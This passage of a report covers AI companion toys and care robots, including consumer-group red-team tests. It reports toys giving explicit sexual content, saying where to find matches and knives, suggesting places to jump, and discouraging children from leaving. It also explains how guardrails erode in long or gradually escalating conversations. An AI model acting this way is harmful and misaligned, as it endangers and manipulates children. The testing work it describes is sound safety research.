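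Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act defines emotion recognition as inference from biometric data, such as a face or tone of voice. A wellness coach in a European school could therefore not infer stress from a pupil's expression to adjust its advice. Software that reacts only to words appears to fall outside the ban. Teachy Mini, for example, searches what the learner says for phrases such as "I don't understand this" and then simplifies its explanation.

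The ban also covers only reading emotions, not displaying them. Under this article, Ameca can still scrunch its brow, and Sally's avatar can still tell a bullied pupil "I'm really sorry that happened to you". The ban would probably not have stopped either purchase, because Realbotix says that Sally has no facial recognition and Altus has not said that its Amecas read emotions.

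## Talking toys for young children

A robot tutor normally works with a teacher close by, but a child who may be only three can talk to a toy at home for an hour with no adult listening. These toys come as teddy bears, rabbits, rockets and small wheeled robots, and many cost $100 to $200. About their production, Bacon's *AI-powered children’s toys are here, but are they safe?* (2025) reports that 1,500 companies make them in China. In December 2025 the American nonprofit Common Sense Media surveyed 1,004 parents of children aged eight or younger and found that 49% had bought an AI toy or were considering one, according to CapRadio's *Study warns AI toys pose unacceptable risks to young children* (2026).

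### How a toy talks

*Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) contrasts these toys with Mattel's 2015 Hello Barbie. That doll sent a child's voice over Wi-Fi to a server, which chose a reply from thousands of lines that writers had scripted. A toy built on a language model composes each reply on the spot, so nobody can read its lines in advance.

The new toys use the same processing chain as most voice agents and reach the language model over Wi-Fi. They differ in when they listen. FoloToy's teddy bear Kumma records only while the child presses a button in its paw. The wheeled robot Miko 3 starts listening when it hears its name. Curio's stuffed rocket Grok, which is unrelated to Elon Musk's chatbot, listens whenever it is on, and several times it joined in while researchers were talking to each other.

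The model is usually one that an AI company made for adults. The toy maker adapts it mainly by adding written instructions before every conversation. The maker might write that the model is playing a cheerful bear, that the user is five, and that a grown-up should answer questions about certain subjects. Some makers add a separate filter that checks the child's words or the model's reply.

Several companies control one toy. The AI company trains the model and decides who may build on it. The toy maker usually chooses the personality, the instructions and how much the toy remembers. National Law Review's *California AI Toy Bill Brings Software Behavior Into Product Safety* (2026) adds that another firm may connect the model to the hardware, and that a hosting provider may install updates that change the toy after a family has bought it. Kumma's owner can also choose a different language model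 on a website.

Parents can struggle to find out which model a toy uses. According to WSB-TV's *‘Would you like to learn how matches work?’*, Miko's engineers said that the smaller Miko Mini has a model designed from scratch. Some months earlier, Murray and colleagues had found a page on the company's website that listed the same toy's model as "GPT".

OpenAI does not allow children under 13 to use ChatGPT, but it lets toy makers build products for them on its models if they keep minors safe. It offers these companies tools for detecting harmful content, though it is unclear whether they have to use them. Google prohibits the use of its Gemini models in products for under-18s, yet researchers found Gemini in at least two toys, according to The Defender's *‘Not for Kids’*. In practice, the AI company knows most about how its model fails but leaves a much smaller toy maker to make it safe for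 a three-year-old.

### Tests by adults

Murray and colleagues work for the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group that has reported on dangerous toys for four decades. For the 2025 report they bought four AI toys, one of which could not stay online long enough to test. They asked the other three about dangerous household objects, sex, drugs and violence, sometimes at the start of a conversation and sometimes during one lasting ten minutes to an hour. The testers were all adults, and developmental psychologists advised them on the method.

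At the start of a conversation, all three toys tended to avoid questions about sex, drugs and violence. They did less well on household dangers. Grok told the researchers where to look for plastic bags, Miko 3 for plastic bags and matches, and Kumma for plastic bags, matches, knives and pills. The toys differed much more in longer conversations. Grok kept to its limits, and Miko 3 forgot each prompt almost at once. Kumma, running OpenAI's GPT-4o, discussed sex in explicit detail and brought up sexual topics that the researchers had not mentioned.

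OpenAI suspended FoloToy's access, and FoloToy withdrew its AI toys. About two weeks after the report appeared, the Kumma bear was back on sale with what the company called reinforced safety modules. FoloToy's chief executive, Wang Le, later said the bear now used a more advanced OpenAI model and objected that the testers had "used some words children would not use" (Newsmax's *AI Toys Look for Bright Side After Troubled Start* (2026)).

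PIRG tested seven toys for its 2026 report. Two of them, both marketed for children as young as three, ended up in sexually explicit conversations. The safeguards of the Alilo Smart AI Bunny began to weaken after about 20 minutes and those of the GoLabs AI Panda after 30 to 40, according to KERO's *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*. Amazon, Walmart and Macy's removed their listings for the toys PIRG flagged.

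Kumma and Miko 3 had improved, and parents can now turn off Miko 3's chatbot while keeping its games and stories. A third toy, the Ebloma ILY Yeti, mostly kept to its limits on mature content (ConsumerAffairs, *These popular Christmas toys could put your kids at risk*, 2026). But all seven toys still gave some information about where to find dangerous household items such as matches, knives or bleach, and two gave instructions for lighting a match, according to CBS News' *Maryland group shares annual "Trouble in Toyland" list ahead of holiday shopping*.

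Wang's objection has some merit. PIRG's testers probed deliberately and persistently, and Murray and colleagues think a child is unlikely to ask the same questions about sex. The seven toys are also a tiny part of the market, and PIRG did not pick them at random. The tests therefore show what these toys can do, but not how often they do it in real homes. But a child could easily ask where the matches are without any special vocabulary.

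Adult testers can also miss faults, because their speech is much easier to recognise than a small child's. Even with adult testers, Miko 3 in 2025 sometimes misheard its own name as "CS GO", a shooting game for players aged 17 and over, and then talked about the game when the user's age was set to five.

### Why guardrails weaken as a conversation grows

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows.

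The way a language model works suggests why. For every reply, the model takes in the toy maker's instructions and the conversation so far as one long text, and continues it. If the instructions are 400 words long and the child and the toy together add 100 words a minute, the instructions make up 44% of the text after five minutes, 17% after 20 and 9% after 40. A share of the text is only a rough guide to influence, but the statement that the user is a small child has less and less effect as the conversation grows.

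Models also tend to continue in the manner of the preceding conversation, so one slightly unsuitable reply makes another more likely. If a tester approaches a forbidden subject in small steps, no question is very different from the one before. And if the conversation grows too long to send to the model in full, the software may drop the oldest part. This explanation fits PIRG's description of the Bunny and the Panda, which at first treated the tester as a child but later stopped. PIRG could observe only what the toys said, however, so the exact cause in each toy is unknown.

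A separate filter that checks each reply on its own should not weaken as a conversation goes on, so it should have blocked the explicit replies whenever they came. The toys that failed probably had no such filter, or a poor one.

Another remedy is to limit the toy's memory. In 2025 Miko 3 normally kept nothing from one prompt to the next, so its limits could not weaken over a long conversation. The Turkish company Elaves plans to time-limit and regularly reset conversations with Sunny, its language-teaching toy. Limiting memory has a drawback for children. When a researcher told Miko 3 his favourite colour and immediately asked what it was, the robot could not tell him.

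GoLabs, by contrast, gave the Panda a long-term memory that let it pick up a conversation a month later. Once its guardrails had failed, switching it off and on did not restore them, presumably because the toy reloaded the old conversation. R.J. Cross of PIRG points out that an older brother or a parent might make the guardrails fail for fun, leaving them off for the younger child who plays with the toy next. That child would not need to use any unusual words to get unsafe responses.

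### A better test

Someone who tried the Bunny or the Panda for only ten minutes would probably not have found the explicit content. Murray and colleagues advise parents to try a toy for at least an hour before giving it to a child, but other conditions of the trial also matter.

| Condition | What the tester does | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Asks the same question after 5, 20, 40 or 60 minutes, in separate conversations | Guardrails that weaken with time |
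| Memory | Comes back after a day and after a month | Unsafe topics that return later |
| Restart | Switches the toy off and on after a bad conversation | A restart that clears nothing |
| Second child | Has a "younger child" take over from an older one | One child's conversation affecting another's |
| Repetition | Runs every test many times | Answers that vary by chance |

The conversations have to be separate because the model's input at minute 40 still includes a question about matches from minute 5. Repetition matters because language models' answers vary somewhat randomly. When a producer at WSB-TV asked the Alilo Bunny where the matches were, it declined to help. A reporter asked a similar question on another occasion, and the toy suggested a kitchen drawer and offered to explain how matches work.

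The formula behind the rule of three gives the number of times to repeat each test. If a fault appears in one conversation in five, a single test misses it 80% of the time, and 14 tests all miss it only about 4% of the time (0.8^14 ≈ 0.04). Four conversation lengths, with and without a restart, and with the same child or a new one, make 16 combinations. Running each combination 14 times takes 224 conversations and about 117 hours of talk.

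One tester could do that in three weeks, and software playing the child could do most of it unattended. A company that sells thousands of toys could afford this. But it covers only one question and one version of the model, and Kumma's owners can choose among several models. The month-long memory tests would be in addition to this.

### Fourteen children and Gabbo

In a study published in March 2026, Emily Goodacre, Jenny Gibson and colleagues at Cambridge examined how young children play with a talking toy. They filmed 14 children at London children's centres playing with Gabbo, a soft toy from Curio, and then interviewed each child and a parent, using a drawing activity to help the conversation. They also surveyed early-years educators and held discussions with some of them and with 19 leaders of children's charities. The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards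 to protect young children* describes the work as the first systematic study of how these toys may affect development up to the age of five.

Gabbo often misread children's feelings. When a three-year-old said "I'm sad", the toy misheard, replied that it was "a happy little bot" and suggested keeping the fun going. Such mistakes are likely because speech recognisers cope badly with children of this age. When a five-year-old said "I love you", the toy answered, "As a friendly reminder, please ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided." This looks like a guardrail against inappropriate intimacy, worded for an adult. A filter strict enough to stop explicit talk can also hurt an affectionate child.

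Goodacre's main worry is that a child who tells the toy about a feeling may not then tell an adult. If the toy also responds badly, nobody comforts the child, and the parent may never know there was anything to respond to.

Gabbo was also poor at pretend play. When a three-year-old offered it an imaginary present, it said it could not open the present and changed the subject. With a rag doll, the child could have imagined the doll's response and continued the game. Gabbo also ignored children's interruptions and sometimes mistook a parent's voice for the child's, and several children became visibly frustrated. Goodacre says these failures of turn-taking stopped the play from progressing, according to SoylentNews (2026). Toys like this work best with one speaker at a time, but children of this age mostly want to play with other people.

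Most of the parents and educators thought AI toys could help children learn to communicate. But many worried that children would form one-sided relationships with them, and some educators feared that the cost would put poorer children at a disadvantage. Almost half of the educators surveyed did not know where to find reliable information about AI safety for young children, and 69% said their sector needed more guidance.

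The researchers kept the sample small so they could study each child's play in detail. With 14 children and one model of toy, they could find problems but not measure how common those problems are. For example, Gabbo did not bring up drugs with any of these children, but the true share of children affected by such a fault could still be as high as 19% (the 95% upper bound). The study was also not designed to show whether months with such a toy change how a child talks or makes friends.

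The university's announcement does not include a reply from Curio. The company had already said, in response to a Common Sense Media report, that it supports clearer industry standards on parental control, data, "emotional safeguards" and independent evaluation. The Cambridge researchers recommend similar measures, including safety labels, limits on how far a toy may encourage a child to befriend or confide in it, and tests with children before a toy goes on sale.

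### Attachment

Children in the Cambridge study hugged and kissed Gabbo and said they loved it. Children do this with ordinary soft toys too, and Goodacre accepts that it may only reflect a lively imagination, but an AI toy can say it loves them back. In 2025, when a PIRG researcher asked Miko 3 how it would feel if the user went away, it said it would be "very sad". Grok also sometimes discouraged users from leaving. By 2026 Miko 3 no longer responded this way, so a maker can remove this behaviour when somebody complains.

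A child can also lose a companion robot altogether when its maker shuts down. The manufacturer of Moxie, an $800 robot for children, ran out of funding and closed suddenly in 2024. Content filters cannot prevent this kind of loss for a child who believed the robot was a friend.

Common Sense Media tested Miko 3, Curio's Grem and a stuffed dinosaur called Bondu, and gave AI toys an overall rating of "Unacceptable" in its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026). It found that 27% of the toys' responses were not appropriate for children, according to Klein's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026). That figure depends on which questions the testers asked, so it does not measure how often an ordinary child would hear such responses.

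One of its examples is more worrying than the percentage. A researcher told Miko 3 that they liked jumping off high things, which a four-year-old might well say, and the robot suggested places where a fall could kill, according to New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, in FOX 5 NY's *Hochul signs 5-year ban on AI chatbot toys in New York*.

Common Sense Media (2026) advises against AI toys for children aged five and under, and urges extreme caution for those aged 6 to 12. It also found cuddly, colourful toys labelled 13+ whose advertisements showed children aged three to eight. It says a better toy is possible in theory, but the toy would have to avoid fostering emotional dependence, add to a child's contact with people instead of replacing it, and make clear that it is a machine.

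### Certify the toys or ban them

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on 10 September 2026. SB 867 bans the manufacture and sale of toys with companion chatbots until 1 January 2031, and SB 1119 regulates companion chatbots for children more generally.

SB 867 covers any physical product made or marketed for play by children under 16. Its definition of a companion chatbot comes from an earlier California law: an AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many interactions. A maker can comply only by changing the toy so that it no longer fits this definition; as National Law Review explains, adding filters, parental controls or time limits is not enough. A toy with no lasting memory and no talk of friendship might escape the ban, although a court could disagree. The Panda would be unlikely to escape it because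 its memory lasts a month.

Companies that run companion chatbots instead have duties under SB 1119. From July 2027 they need procedures for children at risk of self-harm, and from January 2029 they need annual risk assessments and independent audits, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts Five Children’s Online Privacy Laws* (2026). They must also notify parents in certain cases. OpenAI publicly supported the bill (Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026)).

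Supporters of certification can point to Kumma and Miko 3, which both improved within a year of bad publicity. A compulsory test could lead to similar improvements in toys that no consumer group buys to test. American law already requires independent laboratories to test children's toys for hazards such as lead and small parts, and regulators could require tests of conversation too. A ban would treat careful makers like careless ones, and children could still use similar chatbots on a parent's phone. Gibson, who co-wrote the Cambridge study, wants strict rules but has not called for a ban. She compares the toys to adventure playgrounds, where adults accept some risk in play (The Week's *Why AI-powered toys are ringing alarm bells*). The Toy Association, an industry group, opposes moratoriums and favours studying the toys' safety.

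However, a certificate's value depends on the tests behind it. Curio has the independent kidSAFE label, but its toy Gabbo still answered a child's affection with a notice about guidelines.

The best argument for a ban is that some of the risk comes from toys that work well. Cross regards bad content as fixable and worries more about a toy that becomes a child's best friend. An audit can count explicit replies in a few weeks, but effects on friendships and language may take years to appear, and nobody has followed children for that long. Audits under SB 1119 do not begin until 2029, when a child who is three today will be five or six. The benefits are unproven, and families have plenty of other toys. A ban is also easier to enforce, because an inspector can check whether a toy has a companion chatbot without testing it in a long conversation.

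The arguments for the ban outweigh those against it for children aged five and under. Cambridge and Common Sense both found the most to worry about in this age group, which is also the least able to understand that the toy has no feelings. The case for the ban is much weaker for 15-year-olds, whom SB 867 also covers but none of these studies observed.

New York has set a lower age limit. In November, Hochul signed a five-year ban on AI chatbot toys for children aged 12 and under. It takes effect on 22 February 2027, so shops can still sell the toys this Christmas, according to ConsumerAffairs' *New York bans AI chatbot toys for five years* (2026). In October, she also signed the state's bill on unsafe companion features (Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026)). That law targets replies like Miko 3's old claim that it would be very sad.

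Both toy bans are temporary. They will make the missing evidence about the toys' effects on child development harder to collect in the two states, because fewer families there will own the toys. Unless researchers follow children elsewhere for several years, California's legislators will know little more about these effects in 2031 than they did when they passed the ban.

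## Robots that move among patients, care-home residents and children

Talking toys and most robot tutors stay where they are put, but robots in hospitals and care homes often move among people who are frail, confused or still drowsy from an anaesthetic. A moving robot can hurt someone even when everything it says is right. In trials of hospital and care-home robots, researchers have mostly asked patients and staff for their opinions. The documented injuries happened elsewhere, mainly at shows in parks, museums and shopping centres.

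### A robot on two surgical wards

Mlakar, Smrke and colleagues (2025), in *A randomized pilot study evaluating socially assistive robot effects on patient engagement*, tested a Pepper robot with surgical patients at the University Medical Center in Maribor, Slovenia, between June 2023 and May 2024. Pepper is also the type of robot that misheard the German biology pupils. It took patients through the admission questionnaire, explained wound care, demonstrated physiotherapy exercises, asked about pain and answered questions about visiting hours. It had no language model and followed fixed dialogues with replies that clinical staff had approved in advance, so it could not invent medical advice.

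Patients met the robot every day in a room set aside for it. An experimenter started each dialogue, watched it and stepped in when it went wrong. The results therefore apply to a supervised robot in its own room and are weak evidence about one that moves around a ward alone.

A research assistant tossed a digital coin to assign each enrolled patient to standard care plus the robot (118 patients) or standard care only (111). All had come in for planned procedures. The trial excluded emergency patients, people with dementia or special needs, and anyone who could not communicate verbally. These exclusions are reasonable for a first trial, but they leave out many of the people a moving robot is most likely to hurt.

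| Average score (higher is better) | Standard care, before and after | With robot, before and after | p for the difference in change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient engagement, 1 to 5 | 4.31, 4.20 | 4.32, 4.34 | 0.22 |
| Perceived quality of care, 1 to 7 | 6.33, 5.89 | 6.36, 5.93 | 0.97 |
| Freedom from pain and discomfort, 1 to 3 | 2.44, 2.40 | 2.36, 2.51 | 0.04 |

The first two rows were the trial's main outcomes, and the robot made no clear difference to either. Mlakar and colleagues emphasize the third, pain, more and suggest that hospitals explore robots for managing it. But pain was one of nine comparisons between the groups. If the robot had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95^9, or 37%. Doctors treating the robot group could also use decision-support software on their ward rounds, so the trial cannot separate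 its effect from the robot's.

The robot group lost many more patients than the control group. All 111 control patients reached the first questionnaire, compared with 95 of the 118 in the robot group. By discharge, the control group had lost 10% of its patients and the robot group 33%. The paper describes retention as high and reports no selective dropout, but its test for selective dropout began after the first 23 losses, all in the robot group. Patients who were too ill for the robot or disliked it may be missing from the results, so the groups in the table are no longer the ones produced by random assignment.

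Of the 50 patients lost across both groups, 23 left their questionnaires incomplete and 12 refused to continue. Most of those who refused in the robot group did not want to wear digital health monitors, sometimes because of pain or worsening health. Another seven moved to a different department, had their procedure rescheduled or, in rare cases, died. Three felt unwell or uncomfortable with the intervention, and five left for unclear reasons.

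The paper nevertheless reports no harms in either group. Nothing suggests that the talking robot caused the surgical patient's death, but any death during a trial counts as an adverse event, and the three patients who felt unwell or uncomfortable may also have had adverse events. "No harms" presumably means that nobody attributed any harm to the robot. None of the trial's listed outcomes measured harm, and the staff and researchers knew which patients had the robot.

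The team also recorded speech recognition accuracy, response times and navigation performance, but did not check whether patients who had more technical trouble were more likely to leave. The main article does not report how often the experimenter had to step in, which would be the most useful number for safety because each time, an unsupervised robot would have failed a patient.

### How large a trial would have to be

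A control group can show whether a robot adds to harms that happen anyway, such as falls, but only if the trial is large enough. Let p₁ be the share of patients harmed under standard care and p₂ the share harmed with the robot. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

patients. The 7.84 comes from those two percentages. Suppose that 1% of surgical patients fall during their stay and that the robot doubles this to 2%. Then

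n = 7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.0196) / 0.0001 ≈ 2,300

so the trial would need about 4,600 patients, 20 times as many as Maribor recruited. With Maribor's numbers, the formula gives a good chance of noticing the robot's effect only if it raised the rate from 1% to about 9%. A trial like this can expose a robot that hurts one patient in ten. It would almost certainly miss one that hurts one patient in a hundred, and a hospital that treats thousands of patients a year would want to know about that robot as well.

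### Collisions with a 4-kilogram robot

The care-home study in which researchers asked most directly about collisions took place in the Noto region of Japan, after an earthquake in January 2024 and torrential rain later that year. For *Nonverbal AI-Based Communication Robot for Staff in Disaster-Affected Care Facilities*, Haba, Miyashita and colleagues (2026) placed a LOVOT in three units of two facilities, hoping to comfort the staff, most of whom had suffered damage to their own homes or families. LOVOT is a warm, wheeled robot that is 43 centimetres tall and weighs 4.2 kilograms. It cannot talk, but it approaches people, makes noises and lets them pick it up.

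Each unit had the robot for two weeks, went without it for two, and then repeated the cycle. The 49 staff who answered every questionnaire showed no measurable change in well-being or quality of life. They also rated, on a scale of 1 to 5, the extent to which they felt unsafe, the robot caused falls or accidents, and they collided with it.

Most of the safety scores were low, but the median for collisions in the short-stay unit was 3 in both periods with the robot. That is compatible with the study's report of no adverse events caused by the robot, because a care worker who bumps into a soft 4-kilogram robot usually comes to no harm. But a resident with a walking frame who trips over it could break a hip. The robot stayed around the staff stations and no residents answered the questions, so the scores come from the people it was least likely to injure. Haba and colleagues warn that its sensors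 cannot avoid every object and that facilities need rules for places where frail residents may walk.

The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the periods on any safety question. But they asked about safety only while the robot was there, so the test compared the robot's first fortnight with its second and could not detect a danger that was the same in both.

Even a comparison with robot-free weeks would prove little in groups this small, since the short-stay and general care units had 12 participants each. Suppose that three of 12 residents fall on a ward with a robot, and none of 12 fall on a similar ward without one. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, gives p = 0.22, which is not significant. That result would not show that the robot is safe, because the 95% confidence interval for its effect runs from about four fewer falls per 100 residents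 to 53 more.

Researchers using a significance test assume that the robot makes no difference unless there is strong evidence that it does. This protects them from announcing a benefit that isn't real, but in a safety study it can also lead them to miss real harm. Correcting for the number of questions tested increases that risk. In the short-stay unit, ratings for falls and accidents rose between the two periods, with a p-value of 0.09 before correction and more than 0.99 after it.

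A non-inferiority test is better because it reverses the burden of proof. Before the trial, the researchers and the care home agree on the largest increase in harm they would accept, say one extra fall per 100 residents. The robot passes only if the whole confidence interval for the increase lies below that limit. A trial that is too small fails because its interval is too wide.

### A stop command that did not always work

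Needles frighten many children, and a robot can distract them. A meta-analysis of ten trials with 815 children found that robots reduced anxiety and distressed avoidance during needle procedures, but it found no statistically significant reduction in pain or fear. Earlier robots mostly followed a script or had a person controlling them. *Bringing a socially assistive robot to the paediatric emergency department* (Foster, Stinson and colleagues, 2025) describes a more independent robot, built on the small NAO humanoid, for children who need an intravenous line.

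Before building the robot, its developers asked 11 doctors, nurses and child life specialists what it must never do. The staff insisted that it must not talk over a clinician who is giving information, or behave inappropriately, for instance by joking while a child cries or carrying on while a child has a seizure. They also wanted to be able to pause it or switch it off at once.

The robot's software plans each step from an estimate of the child's state. If the child seems very anxious, the robot may dance as a distraction, move on to breathing exercises and then reassess the child's anxiety. If the child is very anxious and has lost interest, the robot stops, since another voice in the room could make things worse. A camera estimates emotion and gaze from the face, but children often wear masks and staff walk in front of the lens, so a research assistant with a tablet confirms or corrects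 the estimates and can halt the session.

The team tried the robot with 25 children aged 5 to 11 in two Canadian emergency departments. In the first round, with 13 children, it occasionally failed to stop when asked. It also danced without music, repeated songs and left long pauses. The second round, with 12 children, had fewer glitches, and the team judged the robot ready for a full trial. Even if the stop command worked for all 12, its true failure rate could be as high as 22%. A technician could lower that limit without involving children by pressing stop 300 times in an empty room, partway through every dance and sentence. If the robot stopped every time, the limit would fall to about 1%.

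The robot was designed to end the session by itself in some situations, such as a medical complication. The operators did not understand why this happened, so they began to avoid the answers on the tablet that led to it. Nobody reported this. The engineers discovered it because some expected paths never appeared in the logs, and they then reworded the questions and retrained the staff. A safety feature that interrupts people's work without explanation gives them a reason to avoid triggering it, and a demonstration with the designers in the room would probably not reveal this.

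Other logs showed that operators pressed pause more often than expected, because they had found that pausing helped when something else distracted the child. The engineers therefore added a proper way to report a loss of attention. Foster and colleagues recommend controls that let a person override the robot, cautious default behaviour when information is missing or wrong, and training for operators. They also report that the work took a lot of support. The engineers could not be present in the departments, internet access was poor, and somebody had to carry the tablet out of the department to send the logs.

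### Kicks, a fall and a fright

Neither Pepper nor NAO is strong or heavy enough to do much damage. Newer humanoids are more powerful, and several hurt people in 2026. Those incidents happened in public places, not on wards or in classrooms, and most involved martial arts, which care robots don't need to perform. They are still relevant here because the people hurt were often children or older people, and some of the causes would be the same in a hospital.

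In June, a Unitree G1 humanoid robot kicked a boy in the stomach during a show in Xinjiang, in north-west China. He was not seriously hurt, but his mother complained that staff were slow to react, according to NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral*. 中国新闻周刊's *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026) reports that the show was at an amusement park in Urumqi's botanical garden and that no solid barrier separated the robot from a crowd of children.

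The same article describes a worse injury in November 2025, when a Unitree robot at a science museum in Xiangyang kicked a five-year-old girl in the face. She lost four teeth and needed three stitches. The museum said the operator had misjudged the safe distance, and he was reportedly still in training. The girl was visiting with her kindergarten, according to Yicai's *机器人表演伤人，谁该为安全兜底？* (2026), so this incident was closer than most to a school's ordinary activities.

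Cordons do not always keep children away from robots. In March 2026, staff at a shopping centre in Linyi put up a cordon around four humanoid robots and told people to keep back, but children climbed over it, and a robot's leg hit one of them during a routine. The rental company said the robots could not promptly stop a movement once they had received the command. Yicai also quotes a former rental worker who says operators need no licence and a quick learner can pick up the controls in an hour or two.

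In the second of the year's widely shared incidents, a video from February shows a G1 losing its balance in front of a crowd. A man who appears to be its operator tries to catch it, but the robot thrashes its limbs as it hits the ground and strikes him in the nose, which bleeds heavily (*Video Shows Man Bleeding After Flailing Robot Kicks Him in Nose*, Futurism). Eren Chen, who says he works for a competing robotics company, blamed reinforcement learning, a training method in which software tries out movements, usually in simulation, and keeps those that earn a reward. If the robot is rewarded for getting up and the simulation contains no people, it doesn't learn to avoid kicking them. Unitree had not confirmed this explanation, but other videos of falling G1s often show the same thrashing.

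A care home would also have to plan for the man's reaction. Care workers instinctively reach out to steady anyone who stumbles, so they would need training not to do this with a robot.

The third case involved no physical contact. On the evening of 5 March, a woman in her seventies was looking at her phone in a Macau street when she noticed a humanoid robot behind her. She argued with it, felt unwell and went to hospital, which later discharged her, according to the police statement in RTP's *Mulher hospitalizada em Macau após incidente com robô humanoide*. The robot belonged to a tutoring centre that used it for promotions, and an employee was testing it at the time. The centre's head said that the pavement was narrow, that the robot had waited behind her, and that its lights may have startled her (The Indian Express). He also said it was running partly on programmed instructions and partly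 under remote supervision.

On that account, the robot stopped and kept its distance, as a collision-avoidance system should, but the place where it stopped led to the harm. A test that counts only contacts would record this as a success, even though a frail person startled by a robot can fall without being touched. On a ward, a robot should approach from the front and make a quiet sound as it comes, and its testers should count people who are frightened as well as those who are injured.

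In March 2024, a wheeled delivery robot in a restaurant in Chaozhou knocked over a running child under four and cut the skin above the child's eye. People's Daily Online reports that a court made the restaurant pay half of the losses, because the restaurant could not show that it had taken enough care and the child's guardian had also been careless. A care home could not easily share the blame in this way, because it both runs the robot and is responsible for watching over the residents.

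These reports do not give a rate of injury. Analysts put the number of humanoids installed worldwide in 2025 at about 15,000, according to RTP, but nobody has published how many hours they spend near the public, and minor injuries that nobody films rarely make the news. The cause of an incident is also hard to establish, because the manufacturer usually holds the robot's data. In September 2026 China's Supreme People's Court confirmed that people who cannot obtain evidence themselves may ask a court to collect it. Hospitals and care homes can avoid much of this difficulty by requiring access to the logs in the purchase contract.

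### The energy of a fall

A robot that stands upright stores energy simply because its mass is off the ground. If it falls, the energy released is

E = m × g × h

where m is its mass, g is 9.81 metres per second squared and h is how far its centre of mass drops. The G1 weighs about 32 kilograms, according to Ta Nea's *Ρομπότ χτύπησε παιδί κατά τη διάρκεια επίδειξης* (2026). If its centre of mass drops 0.7 metres, a fall releases

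32 × 9.81 × 0.7 ≈ 220 joules

or 240 joules if the mass is 35 kilograms, a figure often given for the robot with its battery. The same energy would come from dropping a 22-kilogram suitcase from a height of one metre. The drop of 0.7 metres is slightly generous for a robot about 1.3 metres tall, but most of the uncertainty lies in how much of the energy goes into a person and how much into the floor.

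A moving robot that stays upright has kinetic energy ½mv², where m is its mass and v is its speed. The table compares the two kinds of hazard, using illustrative speeds and heights.

| Event | Energy |
|---|---|
| LOVOT (4.2 kg) rolls into a shin at 0.5 m/s | 0.5 J |
| Pepper (28 kg) drives into someone at 0.5 m/s | 3.5 J |
| Loaded delivery robot (200 kg) hits someone at 0.8 m/s | 64 J |
| Someone drops LOVOT from 1 m | 41 J |
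| G1 falls over | 220 J |

Halving a wheeled robot's speed cuts its kinetic energy to a quarter, which is why a low speed limit near beds works so well. Slowing a humanoid down does not reduce the energy of a fall, because a G1 can release 220 joules by falling from a standstill.

The top of the robot also arrives fast. Treat the robot as a stiff, uniform rod of length L that tips over around its feet. Its centre of mass falls by L/2, and all the lost energy becomes rotation:

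m × g × L/2 = ½ × (mL²/3) × (v/L)²

which gives v = √(3gL) for the speed of the tip at the floor. For a length of 1.3 metres this is 6.2 metres per second, or 22 kilometres per hour. A real robot bends and may put out an arm, and a person in a chair would meet its head before it reached full speed. But someone in bed or on the floor would have almost no time to move, and many patients could not move anyway.

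### Why an off switch can knock a robot over

Cutting the power is usually the safest thing to do with a four-wheeled robot. The motors stop, the brakes hold and the robot stays upright because its weight rests inside the area between its wheels. A two-legged robot stays up only because its motors keep correcting its balance. Without power, its ankles can't push back against a lean, so even a small one grows until the robot falls.

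If its legs stay stiff, the robot falls like a pencil balanced on its point. A lean of θ₀ grows to θ₀ × cosh(t/τ) after t seconds, where τ = √(h/g) and h is the height of the centre of mass. When h is 0.7 metres, τ is 0.27 seconds, so a lean of one degree reaches 20 degrees in about one second. If the knees go limp, the robot collapses sooner. An emergency button that simply cuts the power may therefore stop the robot from hitting someone, but the robot will then probably fall on whoever is next to it.

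Freezing in place is no better if the robot has one foot in the air, which may partly explain why the robots in Linyi could not break off a kick. A safer stop cuts the power only after the robot has put its foot down and crouched. That takes a second or more, during which the robot is still moving and depends on the same sensors and software that may have caused the emergency. Once the robot is on the floor, the right response is to cut the power immediately, which would have prevented the thrashing that injured the man in February.

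The stop button thus has to do different things depending on the robot's posture, and a nurse cannot be expected to choose between them. Testers should press the button while the robot is walking, turning, carrying something and getting up, and measure how long the robot takes to stop and how far it reaches before it does. Until those results exist, a hospital has good reason to prefer wheeled robots, or to keep a walking robot more than its own height away from any patient.

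Stop functions and speed limits also depend on secure software. In 2022, researchers found flaws in hospital delivery robots that could have let attackers take control of the robots. The manufacturer fixed the flaws with updates.

### Limits based on healthy adults

For robots designed to work beside people in factories, the international specification ISO/TS 15066 sets limits on how hard a robot may press or strike each part of the body. Its pressure limits come from tests in which a machine pressed on 100 healthy adult volunteers until they began to feel pain. For the chest, the limit is 140 newtons for a sustained push and 280 for a brief bump. The specification models the chest as a spring with a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre, so the energy of the largest permitted bump is

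280² / (2 × 25,000) ≈ 1.6 joules

A falling G1 releases about 220 joules, roughly 140 times the limit. That comparison exaggerates the danger, because the limit is roughly where discomfort begins and a person would absorb only part of the energy, but even 1% of the energy would exceed the limit. The specification makes no allowance for blows to the head, and a robot arm swinging at the height of an adult's waist is level with a small child's face.

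Pain is also the wrong measure for many patients. Thin bones can break and thin skin can tear under a force that a healthy 30-year-old would hardly notice. Someone who has lost feeling in a leg after a stroke may not notice a robot pressing on it, and someone with severe dysarthria may be unable to tell anyone that it hurts.

A push can also knock a person over without hurting at all. For someone who stands still and does not step back, the horizontal force needed is roughly

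F = W × b / H

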